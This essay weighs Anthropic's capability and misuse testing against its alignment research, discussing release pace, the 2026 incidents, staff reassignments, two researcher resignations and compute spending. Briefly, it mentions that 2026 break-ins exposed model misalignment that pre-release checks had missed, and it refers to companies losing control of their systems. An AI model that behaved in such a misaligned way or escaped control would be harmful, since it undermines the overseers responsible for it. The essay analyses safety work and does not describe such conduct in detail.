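A company could test every model thoroughly and publish the scores, yet still not know how to make a very capable model trustworthy. Anthropic's tests did lead to filters and better security, but those mostly restrict what users and thieves can do with Claude. They do much less to stop a model from causing harm during an ordinary assignment.

Conversely, a perfectly obedient model would be useful to a terrorist who got past its filters. Success on one problem therefore can't make up for failure on the other. The right balance between misuse testing and alignment research depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe caused by a person misusing a model would be, compared with one caused by a model that nobody can control.

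Some critics would prioritize neither capability testing nor alignment research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, thought catastrophic risks were overblown, and others told AI companies to work on present harms such as stereotyping and encouragement of self-harm. Anthropic's Safeguards team deals with some of these. The people and resources used for testing could therefore also have gone to work on present harms, not only to alignment research.

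Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he didn't think there was "a method of safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems", as Goldman quoted him. If he is right, the low cost of testing is a weak argument for it, because a test that wrongly reassures a company could do more damage than no test. The break-ins and the inconclusive biology tests partly support him, but the hacking tests measured large changes in ability that outside testers then confirmed.

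Testing is most likely to have displaced slower work around model launches. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room* reports that five team members went through the trial data in a hotel room during the scare over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five people were at least a third of the team at the time. An emergency like that first interrupts the testers' own long-term research, and it takes alignment researchers' time only if someone asks them to help or to review the result.

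Anthropic's statement that testing helps it move "faster, not slower" is less reassuring for alignment research. If testing brings the next model forward, alignment researchers have less time to prepare for it. With a release every three months, eight new models would come out during a two-year alignment project. If releases came twice as fast, there would be sixteen. On this view, testing could mainly reduce the time available for alignment research, and hiring more alignment researchers would only partly make up for the loss.

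That argument assumes Anthropic would have moved more slowly without the tests. It might have moved at the same speed with weaker protections, as several of its competitors appear to have done. Testing has also caused delays, from ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four months for the general release of Mythos-class models. In the March 2025 claim, Anthropic was also describing its own work, and it had good reason to reassure investors and officials that safety wouldn't slow it down.

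### Work that serves both

Testing and alignment research aren't always separate activities. Anthropic did its heaviest round of weapons testing up to that point for the launch of Claude Opus 4, and the model's system card also contained the company's first detailed alignment assessment. The assessment might have been longer or better without the weapons tests, but the launch at least gave alignment researchers an occasion to publish one.

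Tests of autonomy are useful to both capability testers and alignment researchers, because a model's aims matter less if it isn't very capable. Since 2026, the regular Risk Reports have covered misalignment as well as weapons, so the process Anthropic built around dangerous capabilities now also brings evidence about alignment to the chief executive.

The unplanned break-ins of 2026 are the best example. They exposed misalignment that the ordinary pre-release checks had missed, and Anthropic then looked for its cause in training, which is alignment research. A capability test had determined what the alignment researchers worked on in late summer, but it is hard to call that a diversion because the problem was among those they most needed to know about.

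### The engineers who moved and the researchers who left

In August 2026, after those incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, ten times the number of researchers Goldman had counted on the Frontier Red Team a year earlier. The engineers came from product work, and none of the three areas they joined is capability testing or alignment research, so the move isn't evidence that testing took people from alignment. It does show that Anthropic's leaders could move many people quickly once a problem seemed urgent. They may not be able to staff alignment research as quickly, because not all product engineers can become alignment researchers.

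Two resignations soon afterwards drew more attention. Both are in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026).

Joe Benton had led Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, an alignment research team that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. On 11 September he wrote that he had left two weeks earlier. He said companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". He also thought they were investing too little in safety.

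That last complaint concerns how much companies spend on safety as a whole. In the remarks that ETV Bharat reported, Benton didn't accuse testing of taking resources from alignment research. He mostly asked for disclosure, warning that a company could lose control of its systems, or make a sudden leap in ability, without the public finding out. He wanted companies to report their progress, failures and near misses, to follow safety standards, and to let independent bodies check that they did.

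He was leaving to join METR, which evaluates AI systems and the companies that build them. The clearest known move between the two fields was therefore by an alignment researcher who left the company to work in evaluation. One career can't establish a trend, but it suggests that at least one senior alignment researcher thought he could do the most good through outside scrutiny.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data, so he was neither a capability tester nor an alignment researcher. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also said that executives and senior researchers who sounded calm in public expressed fear in private. He objected to the race itself, and a different split between testers and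 alignment researchers wouldn't have resolved that objection.

### The larger competitor

Benton and Coxon both complained about how safety work of every kind compares with the effort to build stronger models, which involves far more money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power were roughly $800 billion by October 2026, and it would need more. He took the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

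Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, had already complained about the company's "massive" internal use of computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and predated his call to slow the frontier. He also argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if its own models are among the best. By that reasoning, resources used to build stronger models are partly used for safety. The argument is convenient for a company that sells those models, and it sets no obvious limit on how much should go to making them stronger.

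Neither the testers nor the alignment researchers control that decision. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing also states that a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing, although a separate trust will generally choose most of the board.

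Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman in 2025 that the test of Anthropic's seriousness would be whether it put its business interests second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. He said nobody could yet know the answer, and that Anthropic's leaders might have changed by the time the question came up. The same leaders were in charge when Anthropic paused its frontier releases in November 2026, and the delay gave both testers and alignment researchers a little more time.
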